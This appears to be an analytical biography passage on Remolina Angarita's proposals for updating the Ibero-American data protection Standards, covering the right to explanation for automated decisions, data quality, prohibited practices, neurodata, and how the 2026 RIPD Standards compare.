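After he left the SIC in March 2022, Remolina turned from enforcing data protection rules to drafting new ones. His longest work on AI is a report for SEGIB on how to update the 2017 Ibero-American Standards. The report uses information up to December 2024, and SEGIB posted it in 2026. In a note on the title page, Remolina takes sole responsibility for its opinions, so the report is not SEGIB policy.

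He considered the update urgent because the 2017 text did not account for devices that read or alter brain activity, or for AI systems that use large amounts of data to make decisions about people. He also warned that better Standards would change little unless countries amended their own laws, and some still had no general data protection law. The RIPD approved its new Standards in May 2026.

### The risks of AI and the UN reports

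Remolina's account of AI covers poor data, faulty algorithms and unexplained decisions. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses a woman in Cali a loan to expand her bakery. Her credit file may still show a debt she has repaid, the software may wrongly treat every change of address as a sign of unreliability, or the refusal may be justified. Without an explanation, she cannot tell which is true, so she does not know whether to correct her file, challenge the bank or borrow less.

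Remolina Angarita treats explanation as part of people's right to defend themselves. This concern dates back to his 2010 criticism of Colombian law on automated decisions.

Much of Remolina's analysis comes from UN report A/78/310, which Brian presented as special rapporteur in August 2023. She recommended that countries write explainability into their laws. Remolina quotes her conclusions at length but does not claim to have helped write them.

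He did work on a later report, A/79/173 of 17 July 2024, in which Brian proposed an update of the UN's 1990 guidelines on computerised files of personal data. Remolina Angarita states in a footnote that he was on the team that helped draft the report and the proposed text. He also names the report as one of three documents behind his amendments to the Standards. The others are a 2023 resolution of the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, and the proposed Inter-American convention. Since he helped write two of the three, those two do not independently support his amendments.

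### The right to explanation

Two of the new articles in Remolina Angarita's draft concern what the bank must tell the woman. Under an article on transparency, it would have to inform her:

- that it uses AI or another automated process;
- what logic the system applies and what information about her it will use;
- whether a qualified person supervises the decision;
- how the decision could help or harm her;
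- that she has a right to an explanation.

Under the right to explanation, if she asks, the bank would have to describe in clear language the information and the process that led to the refusal. The explanation must be truthful, complete and specific to her case, and must accurately reflect the system's reasoning. It must tell her enough to defend her rights or request a review. The bank must also name a responsible human who can hear her objections and start a review of the automated process.

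The bank might satisfy this duty by telling the applicant that her file showed two unpaid instalments from 2023 and that the system would have approved the loan without them. If she has receipts for those instalments, she can then show that the file is wrong. A general statement that the bank considers income and credit history would not be enough.

The EU's AI Act, which Remolina discusses, also includes a right to explanation in Article 86, but only for decisions based on high-risk systems that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. His version applies to any decision that affects someone. It also binds processors, which is awkward because a company that only runs the software for the bank may not know why the bank chose its limits.

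The requirement of accuracy is harder to meet. A scoring model can combine hundreds of variables in ways that its developers cannot explain. Companies often use a second program to estimate which variables mattered most, but the estimate can be wrong. A bank that reported a wrong estimate in good faith would still breach Remolina's rule. To be sure of complying, it would need a model simple enough for a person to follow.

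That may be an acceptable drawback for a loan decision, where simple models often perform well, but it would be a more serious one where a complex model is much more accurate. Remolina Angarita does not address this difficulty in his chapter on AI. His requirement that a human be responsible helps somewhat, since a reviewer can compare the refusal with the woman's bank records without knowing how the model works.

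### Data quality and prohibited practices

Remolina Angarita's amendment to the article on data quality requires personal data to be truthful, verifiable and relevant to their purpose, and prohibits processing partial, incomplete, fragmented or misleading data. This would help the woman if the bank had consulted a file that recorded her debt but not her repayment.

Read literally, however, the prohibition would exclude most of the data that companies use to train AI. A bank's old loan files have gaps and show repayments only by people who received loans, so they are partial however carefully the bank keeps them. In his own summary of the proposal, Remolina describes a narrower ban on data that lead to errors in decisions about human beings. That version would allow training on incomplete files as long as the gaps did not distort the results. The draft article does not contain this limit.

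He probably took the wording from Law 1581, which prohibits the same kinds of data in almost the same words. The SIC evidently does not read the Colombian ban literally, because its 2024 circular sets conditions for training AI models on personal data. Other countries might read the same wording literally, so the narrower version would be safer as a regional model.

Another amendment adds a list of prohibited practices, which Remolina takes from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. It would forbid anyone to process personal data in order to:

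- change people's behaviour substantially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes considerable harm;
- exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect;
- score people on their social behaviour or personality and treat them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did;
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
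- build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality;
- identify people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as the search for victims of certain crimes.

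A credit score based on the woman's repayments would remain legal. But if the bank lowered her score because of her friends on a social network, she could argue that it was using her social behaviour against her in an unrelated context.

The list changes meaning when it is moved from one law to the other. The EU's ban on manipulation applies to AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Remolina Angarita leaves out the techniques and applies the ban to all processing of personal data, so it could cover an ordinary advertising campaign that led people into ruinous debt. He does not say that he intended this wider reach. He also puts some of the EU's exceptions in footnotes and makes real-time identification depend on "requirements" that the draft does not specify, so a legislator would have to finish the drafting.

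### Dignity, precaution and prevention

Remolina Angarita would add three principles to those that govern all processing of personal data. One, dignity, would require states to prevent the use of personal data and technology against human dignity, human rights or society. Another, prevention, would require controllers and processors to take measures against harm to the people whose data they hold.

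The precautionary principle works much as it does in the SIC's 2024 circular. A controller that is unsure whether some processing could cause serious and irreversible harm must refrain from it or take protective measures. Suppose the bank in Cali wants to add the location of applicants' phones to its scoring system but cannot tell whether this would cut off poor neighbourhoods from credit for years. Under the principle, it could drop the idea or run a small trial in which an employee checks every refusal.

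One objection is that precaution may block useful data processing. New data can help people whom the existing system rejects, such as a street vendor who has never had a bank loan but always pays her electricity bill. A rule based only on the possible harm of using her data doesn't account for the harm to her if the system keeps rejecting her.

Remolina's text answers part of the objection, because it lets the controller adopt protective measures instead of giving up the project. But another paragraph extends the principle to any case where no one can establish the medium- or long-term effects of the processing. This covers almost every new AI system, and the paragraph does not repeat the condition that the harm be serious and irreversible. The draft also does not indicate how much protection is enough. A cautious company could not know whether it had done enough, and a regulator could object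 to almost anything new.

### Data protection authorities

These rights are of little use if complaints wait for years. Drawing on a July 2024 European Commission report, Remolina Angarita describes data protection authorities that lack money, staff and technical knowledge and lose specialists to better-paid private jobs. He recommends that authorities be free from political and economic pressure and have larger budgets, continuous training, modern equipment and better pay for their staff.

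These recommendations do not mention a specific country, but they fit the situation of the SIC, which is part of the commerce ministry. Most are advice to governments. In his amendments to the Standards themselves, he asks authorities only to give special attention to vulnerable people and to promote alternatives to formal proceedings, such as mediation.

The RIPD went further than his draft on independence. Article 42 of the 2026 Standards calls for selection on merit, dismissal only for serious cause, a public budget and free choice of staff. But where full autonomy is not feasible, it allows a country to give its authority enough practical autonomy to do its job. Colombia could rely on this clause to keep its authority inside a ministry, though it would still have to show that the minister does not interfere.

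### What the 2026 Standards adopted

The table compares the main proposals with the text that the RIPD approved in Cartagena. Article numbers are those of the 2026 Standards.

| Subject | Remolina's proposal | 2026 Standards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality (art. 19) | Ban on partial, incomplete or misleading data | Reasonable measures to keep data relevant and representative, and regular checks on AI results | Altered |
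| Transparency (art. 16) | Separate article on automated decisions | Similar information, plus the system's main variables and limitations, in the general article | Adopted in substance |
| Explanation (art. 29) | For any decision that affects a person | For some automated decisions | Narrowed |
| Human review (art. 29) | A responsible person who can start a review | A qualified person who can understand the system and depart from its result | Strengthened |
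| Prohibited practices | List based on the EU's AI Act | No such list | Dropped |
| Dignity (art. 11) | Separate principle | Guide to interpreting the other principles | Altered |
| Precaution and prevention | Separate principles | Not among the principles | Dropped |
| Children's data (art. 8) | Stricter safeguards | Stricter safeguards according to risk, with examples | Adopted with changes |
| Neurodata (arts. 2 and 9) | Sensitive data, for health and research only | Sensitive data, with safeguards according to risk | Partly adopted |
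| Vulnerable groups (art. 42) | Special attention from authorities | Policies to give them suitable attention | Adopted |
| Alternatives to formal proceedings (art. 32) | Authorities promote them | Permitted if voluntary, impartial and open to judicial review | Altered |
| International collection | New chapter | A recital, but no chapter | Dropped |

The change to the right to explanation matters most for people who deal with the state. Under Article 29, a person can demand an explanation when an automated decision is necessary for a contract or is based on their consent. The woman in Cali would qualify because she was applying for a contract. She would learn the main criteria and the factors that determined the refusal, which the bank can provide more easily than a full account of how the system reached its decision.

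Her neighbour, whom a government system refuses a housing subsidy, might not have a right to an explanation, because national law can authorise automated decisions and Article 29 does not extend the right to decisions made on that basis. She would still be entitled to general information about how the system works. Remolina's draft was better on this point than the text that replaced it, because it would have given both women an individual explanation.

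The loss of the precautionary principle is less serious, because Article 41 gives companies a procedure to follow, which Remolina's principle did not. It requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, including processing by AI. If the assessment shows that the risk would be high without suitable safeguards, the controller must consult the authority before starting the processing.

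Some wording suggests that the drafters knew his report. The first sentence of paragraph 8.3, on children's data, is identical to the start of the paragraph he proposed under that number, including the unusual phrase "medidas especiales de responsabilidad reforzada" (special measures of reinforced responsibility). The RIPD uses the phrase again for neurodata. Either its drafters worked from his text or they and Remolina used a common source.

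The similarities on automated decisions are weaker evidence, because both texts draw on existing European rules. The Standards also include ideas missing from his amendments, such as an unconditional right to object when a company cites its legitimate interests as the legal ground for using personal data to develop AI.

### Neurodata

Neurotechnology includes any device that records or changes brain activity, from an implant that treats Parkinson's disease to a headset that measures concentration. Remolina Angarita defines neurodata as data that such technology obtains from the central or peripheral nervous system. He would allow the use of neurodata only for health care or for scientific research that aims to relieve suffering or improve health. He would also prohibit any use that manipulates a person's freedom of thought.

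The limit on purposes is very strict. It would stop an employer from using headsets to check whether office staff are paying attention, and a bus company from using them to detect drivers who are falling asleep. The proposed rule has no exception for consent, so the bus company could not use the headsets even if its drivers agreed.

The RIPD chose a more flexible rule that classifies certain uses as high-risk, such as mass surveillance at work and identifying people by their neural patterns, and leaves countries free to ban them. Its definition covers only data about a living person's brain, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the forearm would probably fall outside the Standards, though Remolina's definition would cover it. Two months later, AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº47* (2026), a bulletin from the Spanish data protection agency, announced a document by an RIPD working group on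 neurodata outside health care, which gives guidance on uses that Remolina's rule would have forbidden.

In *Neurotecnologías, neurodatos y el futuro de la humanidad* (April 2026), Remolina Angarita takes the subject beyond data protection. He warns that neurotechnology could produce people whose brains others have programmed, and divide humanity into those with enhanced brains and those without, but he accepts that it also offers hope to people with mental illness. Quoting his 2015 book, he rejects both "technophobia" and uncritical "technofascination". He asks whether everything technologically possible is socially desirable, and says he is offering material for reflection, not answers.

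Most of his legal material comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court decided a case that Guido Girardi had brought against Emotiv, an American company whose Insight headset records electrical activity in the brain. Emotiv had kept Girardi's data for research. The company replied that he had consented and that the dangers he described were hypothetical. The court found that Emotiv had breached his rights to privacy and to physical and mental integrity, and ordered it to delete his data.

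Remolina Angarita acknowledges that the judgment does not examine neurotechnology in depth and was decided on a missing customs requirement. The case also concerned a device that reads the brain, while his most serious warnings are about devices that change it. The case therefore supports his call for strict rules on neurodata much better than his prediction that human beings will be programmed.

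Remolina wants the UN to add neurorights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to adopt a separate declaration on neurotechnology, as it did for the human genome. Such a declaration could guide courts and legislators but would not by itself bind companies.

The article appeared in the first issue (2026) of the AEPD's *Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología*, which uses blind peer review and lists Remolina Angarita on its scientific committee. In a footnote, he points out that a July 2025 UN report on a model law for neurotechnology, also by Brian, cites his 2015 book.

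### Model law and Colombian legislation

Remolina also helped draft a model law on neurotechnology, which he attached to the SEGIB report. He says he wrote it with Ana Isabel Gómez Córdoba and Diana Rocío Bernal Camargo, professors at Universidad del Rosario, and Carlos Julio González, a Colombian senator. The model law has 19 articles and incorporates, with small changes, a 2023 declaration by the legal committee of the Organization of American States.

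The model law would bind public bodies, companies and individuals who develop or use neurotechnology. They would have to assess the effects on human rights before starting research or designing a product. The law would also protect neurodata after death by letting others use them only as the person had wished. The 2026 Standards do not protect neurodata after death because their definition covers only living people.

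Remolina's proposals on AI deal with how organisations handle personal data and make decisions about people. He does not appear to have published a position on Colombia's AI bill (Senate 043 of 2025, House 324 of 2025) or on the loss of human control over advanced AI.
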